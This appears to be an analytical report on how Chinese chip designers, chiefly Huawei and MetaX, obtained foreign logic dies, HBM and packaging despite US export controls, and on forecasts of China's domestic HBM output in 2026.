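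The main findings became public on 3 October 2025, when Bloomberg reported a statement from TechInsights that it had found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in "multiple samples" of the 910C. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*, which retells Bloomberg's story, identifies the memory as HBM2E from both Korean companies. This matches the 910C's published specifications.

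*TechInsights Teardown*, a SemiWiki forum post by KevinK that reproduces a news article, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts came from separate samples. TechInsights must therefore have opened at least two 910Cs, but none of these accounts gives the total.

KevinK's post mistakenly gives the 910C 32 cores and about 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Those figures match Huawei's original Ascend 910 from 2019, while the 910C has 3.2 TB/s. But Bloomberg names the same three manufacturers, so the mistake doesn't cast much doubt on the main finding.

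The SK Hynix memory is the more surprising result, since most accounts of the pre-ban stockpile are about Samsung. SemiAnalysis attributes only 1.6 million of the 13 million stacks, or 12%, to other suppliers and routes. If SK Hynix made all of those, each accelerator contains memory from only one maker, and Huawei draws on the stockpile at random, then a sample of two accelerators would include one with each company's memory about 22% of the time. The teardown is therefore consistent with a stockpile that came mostly from Samsung.

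Some of the SK Hynix memory could also be older than that stockpile. One participant in the SemiWiki discussion thinks Huawei is still using memory it bought in 2020, which would fit SK Hynix's statement that it has not supplied Huawei since. But Huawei would have had very little time to buy it, because SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM2E in July 2020, shortly before the United States cut Huawei off from most foreign-made chips. Nobody has published evidence of the stacks' age.

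### How the manufacturers replied

According to KevinK's post, TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020. Huawei obtained TSMC dies through another company, Sophgo. TSMC says it has cut ties with Sophgo and reported the transactions to US authorities. TSMC also said the dies in the 910C matched ones it had made before it stopped shipments.

In Notebookcheck's more specific version of that reply, the die matched one that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and was not a newer one. A summary in the SemiWiki discussion wrongly treats October 2024 as the date of manufacture, and the discussion's title dates the dies to 2020, but neither date comes from the silicon itself.

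TSMC's explanation is plausible, but a match between two dies shows only that they share a design and process. A foundry can use one set of masks for years, and dies made later would look much the same. TSMC's production records would be better evidence of when it made the dies.

Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with American export rules and no longer do business with Huawei. They did not deny that the memory was theirs. KevinK's post includes no reply from Huawei.

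The post also says the memory is "believed" to have entered China before the December 2024 controls, without saying who believes this. Given the size of the stockpile, this is the most likely explanation for a chip that TechInsights had in its laboratory by August 2025, but it is an inference from the timing. TechInsights could not have confirmed it by examining the memory.

### What memory is in the 950 series?

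Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0. TrendForce describes the first as "self-developed HBM" and the second as a proprietary HBM technology. Both times it was relaying the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, which reported on Huawei's products without opening one.

Epoch AI suspects from a purported photograph that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR. It also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that follows no industry standard.

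In October 2026, Shan and Patel published tests of a working 950PR in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. Huawei's monitoring software has separate columns for HBM and other memory, and it listed all 128 GB as HBM. Shan and Patel also call the memory HBM and write that versions of the 950 chips differ in "HBM stack height".

That seems to contradict Epoch AI, but it is weak evidence about the hardware because the software only shows Huawei's own name for the memory. Shan and Patel mapped which of the processor's cores belonged to which die by measuring how quickly the cores could read data. They did not cut open a memory module, and they suspect some of the versions they list are simulated or exist only for testing.

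According to the published specifications, the full 950PR has 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, while the lesser version has 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s. Capacity and bandwidth both fall by exactly one-eighth, which would make sense if the chip has eight equal blocks of memory and Huawei switches one off. Each block would then provide 16 GB at 200 GB/s, less than half the peak speed of an HBM2E stack.

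Memory that slow could be a group of LPDDR chips. It could also be HBM that failed to reach its intended speed, since Shan and Patel say Huawei sorts its memory by quality and pairs the weaker parts with weaker processors. The total bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s doesn't show that the memory is HBM, because Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches the same figure with graphics memory. Epoch AI's view is reasonable, but no published physical analysis confirms or refutes it.

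A single cross-section of an Ascend accelerator would probably show whether its memory is HBM or ordinary stacked DRAM. HBM has copper vias running through its DRAM dies, whereas ordinary stacked DRAM usually has fine wires connecting the dies along their edges. The cross-section would also show whether the memory module sits on an interposer with the logic dies.

A teardown of the 950DT would reveal more about smuggling, because that chip needs newer memory than the old stockpile could supply. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei was shipping its own HBM "without a named source" and that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. If a laboratory found complete Samsung or SK Hynix stacks under the HiZQ name, Huawei's description of the memory as its own would be false. Finding CXMT dies would support that description.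 Korean DRAM dies on a base die designed by Huawei would be harder to classify, and a laboratory would detect this combination only if it identified the DRAM and the base die separately.

No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of a recent accelerator from Cambricon, MetaX or Iluvatar CoreX, so Guohai Securities' claim that Cambricon's 690 uses HBM3 remains untested.

Some teardown results are probably unpublished. TechInsights sells its analyses to subscribers, and SemiAnalysis has built a teardown laboratory in Oregon that concentrates on data-centre chips for paying clients. Either firm may know more about the 950's memory than it has made public.

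### What a few samples can show

One Samsung stack in one 910C proves that Samsung memory reached Huawei's supply chain, but not how much of it did. The table gives the largest share of all 910Cs that could have logic dies from another foundry, at 95% confidence, if every chip in a random sample had TSMC dies.

| 910Cs in the sample, all with TSMC dies | Largest plausible share with other dies |
|---|---|
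| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Real samples are less informative than this because laboratories take whatever chips they can buy. Two accelerators from one server may come from the same production batch and contain memory from the same delivery.

The memory finding is even weaker evidence of each supplier's share. If TechInsights opened only two 910Cs, one with Samsung memory and one with SK Hynix memory, Samsung's true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Estimates of how much memory each company supplied have to come from sales and production figures.

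A teardown also reveals more about the supply route of a logic die than about that of an HBM stack. A foundry makes a logic die to one customer's design, so TSMC could look up who had ordered the one in Huawei's chip. Samsung sells the same HBM2E stack to many customers, so the design does not show which of them bought it. A laboratory also cannot determine whether the sale was lawful, because that depends on its date, the buyer and what the seller knew.

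### Could date codes identify smuggled stacks?

Memory packages often carry a code for the week the manufacturer finished them. Ahmad and Wagner dated the CXMT memory in Huawei's phone chip to week 45 of 2025, in early November. Nobody appears to have published a date code for the HBM in an Ascend accelerator.

Such a code could prove that a stack was not part of the pre-ban stockpile. If Samsung finished a stack in March 2025, it can't have entered China in 2024, and sending it there would have required an American licence. A 2024 date would be ambiguous, because the stack could have reached China legally that year or sat in a Taiwanese warehouse until 2025 and then crossed the border on a cheap processor. Samsung was moving production away from HBM2E by then, so much of the HBM2E that smugglers handled in early 2025 may well have had 2024 dates.

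The technology can give a rough date when there is no code. Ahmad and Wagner note that the Samsung dies in the Kirin were made with a process that has shipped in volume only since 2022. Samsung must therefore have made them well after the 2020 restrictions on Huawei, and unless the seller had a licence, Huawei presumably got them through an intermediary. The HBM2E in the 910C can't be dated to after those restrictions in the same way, because Samsung and SK Hynix both began producing it in volume in 2020, before the restrictions took full effect. Finding HBM3E would show that the stack was made in 2023 or later, but not whether it left South Korea before the ban.

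The memory's generation can help test one estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that the HBM smuggled in 2025 was HBM3 or HBM3E and that Huawei used it in that year's 910Cs. This would have saved enough older memory for about 150,000 chips, or about a quarter of the 610,000 910Cs in its model. TechInsights reported only HBM2E, but if it opened just two chips, it would probably have missed the newer memory even if Epoch AI were right. A better reason to doubt the assumption is that an HBM stack works only in an accelerator designed for its generation. SemiAnalysis's claim that the Taiwanese route carried HBM2E fits the 910C better.

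Smugglers' methods might also leave physical traces. SemiAnalysis suspects that the Taiwanese packages use low-temperature solder, which often contains bismuth. A workshop that removed and remounted a stack might leave bismuth in the new joints, where a laboratory could detect it. Repeated heating also thickens the layer of copper and tin compounds that forms where solder meets copper. Neither sign would be conclusive, since a careful workshop could clean the contacts and a legitimate manufacturer might rework a faulty package.

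The best evidence may be the electronic identification record that the industry standard for HBM provides for inside each stack. It has fields for the manufacturer, the year and week of production, and a serial number, although a proprietary memory such as HiZQ need not follow the standard. Someone with access to the stack's test connection could read the record, perhaps without taking the accelerator apart. If Samsung or SK Hynix kept sales records by serial number, it could look up the first buyer. Investigators would still have to trace the stack from that buyer to Huawei.

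## How do Chinese designers get packaging outside mainland China?

Chinese chip designers have gone abroad for both logic dies and the packaging that joins them to HBM. Teardowns of Huawei's Ascend chips found dies that TSMC made in Taiwan, but the available accounts suggest that Huawei bought the dies abroad and packaged them in mainland China. At least one smaller designer dealt with overseas suppliers under its own name, until American rules restricted that trade too.

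A foundry that also packages the chips sees the complete product. If the customer instead takes the wafers and sends them to a separate packaging company, the foundry knows much less about what it has helped make, so a customer can more easily conceal the final product from it.

### Which orders are legal?

Chinese companies can still order many advanced chips abroad. Patel and colleagues note that Xiaomi and Oppo have TSMC make their phone processors. Entry 3A090, the American export control on AI chips, does not cover processors with a total processing performance below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

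A data-centre accelerator can also be weak enough to fall outside the control, but since 31 December 2024 its Chinese designer has needed a licence to buy almost any HBM to package with it. CSIS points out that this requirement applies to Chinese companies overseas too, so a designer could find a packaging house in Malaysia or Singapore with the right equipment and still be unable to get the memory there legally without a licence.

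The restrictions began earlier for some designers. According to the Federal Register, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips to the Entity List in October 2023. They included the accelerator designers Biren and Moore Threads. The listings also applied to chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese foundry or packaging house needed a licence to work for these companies even if the chip was below the performance thresholds.

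### What MetaX disclosed about its suppliers

MetaX, an accelerator designer in Shanghai, was not among the companies listed in 2023. It owns no factories, and pays foundries for wafers and packaging houses for assembly and testing. In its IPO prospectus (沐曦, *招股说明书*, 2025), MetaX wrote that some of its suppliers between 2022 and March 2025 were outside mainland China.

The chips MetaX sold in that period were mainly the N100, an inference processor that entered mass production in April 2023, and the C500 series, which followed in February 2024 and can also train models. By the end of March 2025, it had sold more than 25,000 processors.

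MetaX named the firms that supplied its server hardware and electronic parts. It identified only by letter its suppliers of HBM, wafers and most chip processing, which are the most exposed to American controls. The table shows what it paid them, in millions of yuan. A dash means the supplier was not among MetaX's five largest in that period.

| Supplier | Goods or services | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Q1 2025 |
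|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | HBM | 8.0 | 63.6 | 326.8 | 92.1 |
| Company B | Contract processing | – | – | 59.2 | 17.6 |
| Company C | Wafers and contract processing | – | – | – | 15.3 |
| Company D | Wafers and contract processing | – | 56.7 | 398.0 | – |
| Company E | Wafers and contract processing | 7.6 | 36.5 | – | – |

Company D was MetaX's largest supplier in 2024, with sales to MetaX averaging almost 100 million yuan a quarter. It dropped out of the top five in the first quarter of 2025, so MetaX must have bought less than 13.6 million yuan's worth from it. Company C, new to the table, supplied much less than Company D had in 2024.

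We would expect this pattern if Company D were an overseas foundry that stopped serving MetaX when the rules changed. According to 한, the US government ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China, and BIS introduced a new rule for foundries in January 2025. MetaX itself wrote that American policy was limiting its access to advanced foundries and HBM. But MetaX had also built up stocks in 2024 and may simply have needed fewer wafers for a few months.

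Company D sold MetaX both wafers and processing, as a foundry that also packages chips would. TSMC and Samsung both do this, but so do some other foundries, and "contract processing" in the prospectus also covers work on circuit boards. The purchases make it plausible that MetaX's earlier chips were packaged overseas, but they don't establish where the packaging took place.

### MetaX's memory

The same accounts give a rare view of HBM purchases by a Chinese designer other than Huawei. MetaX paid Company A about $45 million for HBM in 2024, five times as much as in 2023. It described the ultimate suppliers of its HBM as mainly foreign, which would be consistent with a distributor between them and MetaX.

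At $143 to $240 per stack, the range used earlier for the pre-ban stockpile, $45 million would buy about 190,000 to 320,000 stacks. The 25,000 processors that MetaX had sold by March 2025 would have needed about 100,000 stacks if each had four. MetaX may have paid more per stack than larger customers, so it may have had fewer left over than this calculation implies. Still, the company said its negative cash flow in 2024 was partly due to "strategic" stockpiling, which it did for fear of supply problems. Its purchases that year would be about 2% of the 13 million stacks that SemiAnalysis says China obtained.

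MetaX bought another 92.1 million yuan of HBM in the first quarter of 2025, slightly above its quarterly average for 2024, although the ban on sales to China had already taken effect. The purchase may have been legal. BIS allowed some shipments already under way to arrive as late as 3 February, a supplier may have had a licence, and a company can record a purchase some time after the goods cross the border. But a Chinese distributor would have needed a licence even to sell memory to MetaX from its own stock.

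MetaX evidently expected further deliveries. At the end of March 2025 it had paid suppliers 1.11 billion yuan in advance, slightly more than its total purchases in 2024. It said it had ordered wafers, HBM and other important materials early and had to pay a large share of the price upfront. It also warned investors that the goods might arrive late or not at all.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

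Huawei obtained TSMC's dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer in Xiamen with links to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it ordered the chip from TSMC, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

The arrangement came to light in October 2024 after TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered in Huawei AI* reports that TechInsights notified TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. Evertiq, drawing on Reuters, reports that TSMC also informed the Taiwanese authorities. TSMC matched the die to a design that Sophgo had ordered and suspended shipments to Sophgo.

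Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. TSMC's match is good evidence that someone ordered Huawei's die in Sophgo's name, but it does not show how much Sophgo's managers knew or how many other companies handled the dies before Huawei got them. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, as part of a group of 14 additions under China and two under Singapore.

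Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other, but neither source published the shipping or production records behind its count. CSIS also cites a *New York Times* interview in which an unnamed Taiwanese official acknowledged that the chips had reached Huawei.

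Huawei paid an estimated $500 million for the wafers, according to a report reposted on SemiWiki that attributes the estimate to Dylan Patel. That is around $170 for each of 2.9 million dies. CSIS calculates that a wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so TSMC must have used at least 36,000 wafers, and more to make up for defective dies.

Huawei would have struggled to get as many dies at home. CSIS's sources said that only about 16 of the 80 dies on each SMIC wafer were fully functional, and that SMIC was making 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. At that rate, SMIC would have needed its entire 7-nanometre output for nine months to make 2.9 million good dies, and it also had phone chips to make and other customers to serve.

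### Where Huawei's dies became accelerators

Unnamed industry sources said the dies went back to China for packaging. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese site TechNews, reported that a third party ordered the chips and shipped them to China, where they were separated and made into AI processors using advanced packaging. One of the industry sources said earlier 910Bs had paired the processor with HBM2E.

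This evidence is second-hand, from people who may not have seen the packaging themselves, but it fits what others have reported about Huawei's stock. Patel and colleagues call the TSMC dies a "die bank" that supported Ascend production through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 they expected Huawei to use it up within nine months. Huawei could keep such a bank only if it received the dies unpackaged. Sending them abroad again for packaging would have meant a second risky export and another company that might recognise them, and the packaging house would also have needed Huawei's HBM.

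Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs "currently survive the advanced packaging process". TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), relying on another outlet's summary, mistakenly presents this yield as the share of 910Cs that had already been packaged.

Two million dies are enough for a million of Huawei's 910C accelerators, of which 750,000 would work after packaging. The higher estimate of 2.9 million dies would give about 1.09 million working 910Cs. Huawei also used some of the dies in 910Bs, which take one each, so the true number of 910Cs must be lower in either case.

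CSIS does not say where this packaging took place. But its sources described work under way in early 2025, months after TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, so they can't have meant chips that TSMC delivered already packaged.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS responded with a rule on what foundries and packaging houses must check before they ship advanced chips. It took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had until 31 January to comply. BIS did not name Sophgo in its explanation, but it wrote that evasion through intermediaries and shell companies was "not hypothetical".

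Until then, foundries had mostly relied on what customers told them. BIS's earlier guidance treated a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and contained HBM, but BIS had since found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a harmless-looking die and have a packaging house combine it with others. Contracts sometimes kept foundries from examining a customer's design, and even foundries that could examine it might struggle to calculate the chip's performance.

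The new rule therefore starts from something a foundry always knows, which is the process it used. It covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, along with any that use non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface. When a foundry or packaging house wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor under entry 3A090.a. Under the January text, it could overcome that presumption in three ways:

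| Who vouches for the chip | What they must confirm |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | The chip's performance is below the limits in 3A090.a |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| An approved packaging house | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

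BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers did not need individual approval at first, but they had to be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The group of countries does not include Singapore or Malaysia.

Companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, cannot be approved or authorised. BIS reasoned that they might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A Chinese designer must therefore rely on the transistor count, confirmed by whoever packages the chip.

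The foundry or packaging house calculates the transistor count by multiplying each advanced logic die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds up the totals for all such dies in the package. This usually overstates the count, since no real design is packed that tightly throughout, so in borderline cases the company can make a closer estimate from the design files. Counting the whole package prevents a customer from staying under the limit by splitting a powerful processor into several small dies.

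The January text initially set the same limit of 30 billion transistors for packages with and without HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rose to 35 billion if exported in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, while for those with HBM it stayed at 30 billion. BIS presumably expected ordinary processors to gain transistors over time and wanted to keep accelerators under the older limit. The wording leaves out 2028, apparently by mistake. Later in the same note, BIS also mistakenly refers to packages "below" the transistor limits, although its own explanation shows it meant those above them.

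### Which packaging houses can vouch for a chip?

The original list of approved packaging houses has 24 companies. It includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which run their own foundries, and large contract firms such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. KESM Industries, a Malaysian testing company, is also on it. BIS chose firms that were already handling advanced logic chips and reviewed each one.

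BIS does not accept packaging houses with a Chinese parent, wherever their plants are. This affects the foreign plants of the three large mainland firms: JCET's factories in Singapore and South Korea, Tongfu's former AMD plant in Penang, and those of Unisem, a Malaysian company that Huatian controls. If a Chinese designer sends a 7-nanometre die to one of these plants, the plant's count of its transistors does not overcome the presumption. Tongfu's Penang plant can still package ordinary AMD processors, because AMD is an approved designer and its own figures are enough.

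Chinese-owned packaging plants abroad offer Chinese designers little legal advantage over packaging at home. Their location might help someone hide a chip's destination, since a delivery to Penang looks less suspicious than one to Shanghai. But the foundry would still have to explain why it shipped an advanced die for an unapproved customer to an unapproved packaging house.

### Huawei's die under the new rule

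If Sophgo had ordered the 910B die from TSMC in February 2025, TSMC would have had to presume that it was a controlled AI chip because it uses a 7-nanometre process. TSMC could not have accepted Sophgo's word about the die's performance, since Sophgo is headquartered in China.

TSMC would then have needed to know who would package the die. If Sophgo wanted bare dies delivered to China, neither TSMC nor an approved packaging house could have confirmed what the finished package contained. The presumption would therefore have applied no matter how few transistors the die had, and TSMC would have needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused.

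If Sophgo had agreed to let ASE package the chip in Taiwan, it would have mattered whether the chip exceeded the limit of 30 billion transistors. CSIS gives the area of the 910B die as 665.61 square millimetres, so it would reach the limit at a density of about 45 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made with a 7-nanometre process, has 54.2 billion transistors in 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, the 910B die would have about 44 billion transistors, and the two dies in a 910C would have about 87 billion.

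The older guidance might not have caught the order, because a 910B die with an estimated 44 billion transistors would have been under the 50-billion warning level, and a bare die has no HBM.

A smaller die could pass the transistor test. At the A100's density, 30 billion transistors take up about 457 square millimetres. A Chinese designer could have an approved company package a chip of that size, but only if its actual performance was also below the limits in 3A090, because passing the test only removes the presumption.

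A front company in Taiwan would have had a better chance than Sophgo. As an authorised designer, it could have given TSMC a datasheet with false performance figures, and the rule would have allowed TSMC to rely on them unless it saw other warning signs. But TSMC would have had to complete a questionnaire about the customer and send BIS quarterly reports naming the designer, the product and the quantity sold. An order for two million dies would be hard to overlook in such a report, especially if the customer was unknown in the industry. CSIS worries that an established designer on the approved list might be tempted to act as a front and place orders for Huawei.

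The rule would probably not have stopped the packages that Faraday and SPIL allegedly made to carry Samsung memory into China. Faraday is Taiwanese, so it could have vouched for its own chip, and SPIL's parent, ASE, is an approved packaging company. A cheap 16-nanometre die would have far fewer than 30 billion transistors. Adding any amount of HBM to the package would not change the result, because BIS wrote this test to catch powerful processors and restricts memory through its HBM controls.

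### How companies adapted in 2025 and 2026

BIS kept the foundry rule in force after the change of administration but stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued the same week, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by the American law firm Miller & Chevalier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been slower to introduce individual approval for designers in allied countries. From 13 April 2026, those not yet approved were supposed to apply, and each would lose its authorised status 180 days after applying. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer at Akin Gump and former senior BIS official, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the existing arrangement for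 allied designers. The extension also gave any front company in Taiwan or South Korea another eight months before it had to apply for vetting. Morrison Foerster has noted that in November BIS reduced the ways packaging houses can clear chips from unapproved designers.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues alleged that Huawei had continued to get chips from TSMC. They believed shell companies had ordered Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor and network switch chips for its CloudMatrix 384 system. They said the processor used TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than the one used for the Ascend dies.

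These chips would be easier to order under a false name than an accelerator because they have ordinary uses and don't need HBM, and a modest server processor may have fewer than 30 billion transistors. But Patel and colleagues introduce the claims with "we believe" and name no shell company. An independent teardown of the Kunpeng 930 could confirm which foundry made it, but not who placed the order or when.

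Even legal orders can help Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues point out that SMIC has more capacity to make Ascend dies because Xiaomi and Oppo get their phone chips from TSMC. By the same reasoning, every switch or server processor that Huawei obtains from Taiwan frees some of SMIC's 7-nanometre production for accelerators.

Other Chinese accelerator designers have had to compete with Huawei for that production. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei has the most influence over SMIC and can limit how much its rivals receive. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's own new factories to leave more of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon. MetaX has since told investors that it began working with mainland suppliers early and designed products around what they could make. In its prospectus, however, MetaX warned that Chinese substitutes of the same quality would be hard to develop quickly.

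### Does offshore packaging supply Huawei?

Huawei's accelerators seem to depend very little on packaging done outside mainland China. The best-documented part of its overseas supply is the logic dies from TSMC, and the available evidence suggests that Huawei had them packaged on the mainland. Packaging houses abroad may still have helped it get memory, if the reports about decoy processors are right.

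Overseas packaging was probably more important to smaller designers, which could legally deal with foreign suppliers for longer, but their output was small. MetaX had sold just over 25,000 processors in total by March 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024. Even if an overseas company had packaged all of MetaX's chips, they would equal only about 5% of Huawei's 2024 shipments.

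## How much HBM and packaging can China supply itself?

Mainland factories already package Huawei's accelerators in large numbers but have only begun to make the HBM the accelerators use. Chinese chipmakers' need for smuggled memory depends mostly on how quickly CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, can replace it.

### What CXMT was making by late 2026

According to AI Frontiers, CXMT was making HBM2 at the start of 2026, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016. An HBM2 stack delivers at most 307 GB/s, while each of the eight stacks in an Ascend 910C has to deliver 400 GB/s. CXMT's HBM2 therefore could not replace Samsung's HBM2E as the stockpile ran down.

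The trade newspaper Digitimes reported in 2025 that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. But Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, wrote in June that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3. They thought it might skip that generation because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. The investment bank Morgan Stanley dates the start of mass production to November, according to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*.

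Downing wrote on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. That need not contradict Morgan Stanley, since a production line can leave its trial phase and still produce very few stacks.

CXMT's HBM3E may also be slower than SK Hynix's. In tests it performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to its HBM3E, according to one of the sources in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). That suggests a speed below about 1,040 GB/s, the midpoint between the two generations' peak speeds. Huawei's 950DT needs about 1,000 GB/s from each of its four stacks, so CXMT's memory could fall short. At HBM3's speed of 819 GB/s, four stacks would give the chip 3.3 TB/s instead of the advertised 4 TB/s.

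Much less is known about XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, but no production figure supports this.

### Where the 20% to 30% yield comes from

Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, according to several accounts, and 장 describes this as what the market had expected. The figure comes from the Reuters story of 28 October, which cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The same people put SK Hynix's yield at around 70%. CXMT did not respond to Reuters.

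| Who gave the figure | Date (2026) | Memory | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | June | Eight-layer HBM3 | about 25% | Model |
| Reuters | 28 October | HBM3E | 20–30% | Two unnamed people |
| Nomura, reported by 장 | 3 December | HBM3E | about 25% | Analysts' estimate, after final testing |
| Morgan Stanley, reported by 장 | 5 December | HBM3E | about 40% | Analysts' estimate |

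Wang and colleagues estimated the 25% yield before the Reuters story, so it is a partly independent check. They assume that 35% of the DRAM dies on a wafer are usable and that 70% of the stacks built from those dies work. They expected lower yields for HBM3E, so Morgan Stanley's 40% is surprising. The two banks may be measuring at different points in production. Nomura's figure applies after final testing, and a yield measured earlier would be higher.

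Reuters defines yield as the share of "chips" that meet specifications, which could mean dies or finished stacks. The comparison with SK Hynix's 70% suggests finished stacks. If the sources meant dies, further losses in stacking would reduce CXMT's yield of finished stacks to perhaps 14% to 21%.

Even the lowest of these yields would not be unusual for a new product. Jang cites a report that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024, although neither company publishes its yields. People in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50% to 70% in the second quarter of 2027.

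CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E because Chinese chip designers can't get enough advanced memory elsewhere. One of Reuters' sources expects CXMT's version to cost more than comparable foreign products, but buyers who already pay several times the world price on the grey market may accept the higher price.

### Three forecasts for 2026

Forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 range from under 2 million stacks to 7 million, partly because they count different things.

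In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million would be enough for 250,000 chips if none were lost in packaging, and 300,000 chips would require 2.4 million.

AI Frontiers predicted "approximately 7 million (primarily HBM3) dies", enough for about 600,000 accelerators, but "dies" must be a mistake for "stacks". With the article's assumptions of eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, 7 million stacks would make 612,500 accelerators. Seven million dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

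Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC to supply Huawei with enough HBM for 240,000 of its 96 GB 950DT accelerators, which have four stacks each. Those accelerators contain 960,000 stacks, and Huawei would need 1.2 million if 80% of packages work. Epoch AI allocates 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's to Huawei in its estimate, so the two companies together would have to make about 1.6 million stacks.

| Forecast | As published | Stacks from all Chinese makers |
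|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million stacks | 2 million (CXMT only) |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 7 million "dies" | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 240,000 950DTs | about 1.6 million |

Timing assumptions could explain most of the gap between Epoch AI's and AI Frontiers' estimates. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes that CXMT reaches that rate in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Epoch AI says these two assumptions cut its total by a factor of four. Without them, the total would be about 6.2 million stacks.

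A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A wafer has room for about 520 dies of 121 square millimetres, the approximate area of an HBM3 stack. At the yields that Wang and colleagues assume, each wafer produces about 16 working eight-layer stacks. If CXMT had run 30,000 wafers a month all year, it would have made 5.7 million stacks. If it increased production steadily and each wafer took five months, accelerators finished in 2026 could contain only 1.4 to 1.8 million stacks. AI Frontiers does not explain how it reached 7 million, but it may have applied a year-end rate to the whole year.

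All three forecasts now look high. If HBM3E production began in November, 2026 output would be two months' worth, from wafers that CXMT started in about June and July. On a steady ramp, that would be 35,000 wafers, enough for about 560,000 stacks at a 25% yield or 910,000 at 40%. Even these figures are generous, because Reuters' sources described production as limited. China probably made fewer than a million stacks of HBM3 or better in 2026, unless CXMT's troubled HBM3 line did better than Wang and colleagues thought. If Huawei received 560,000 stacks, it could build about 112,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

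### Why CXMT doesn't make more

CXMT had enough wafer capacity to make much more HBM, but it had not installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines. According to Wang and colleagues, HBM took up about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT could process each month at the end of 2025, or 2%. Patel and colleagues wrote that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity. At 16 stacks per wafer, 125,000 wafers a month (47% of capacity) would yield 24 million stacks a year, which supports their estimate.

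CXMT also had little financial reason to hurry into HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, and the global shortage has made ordinary memory extremely profitable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Its prospectus for a stock market listing does not mention HBM, and none of the projects the company intends to fund with 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) is specifically for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, because it values domestic accelerators more than CXMT's profits.

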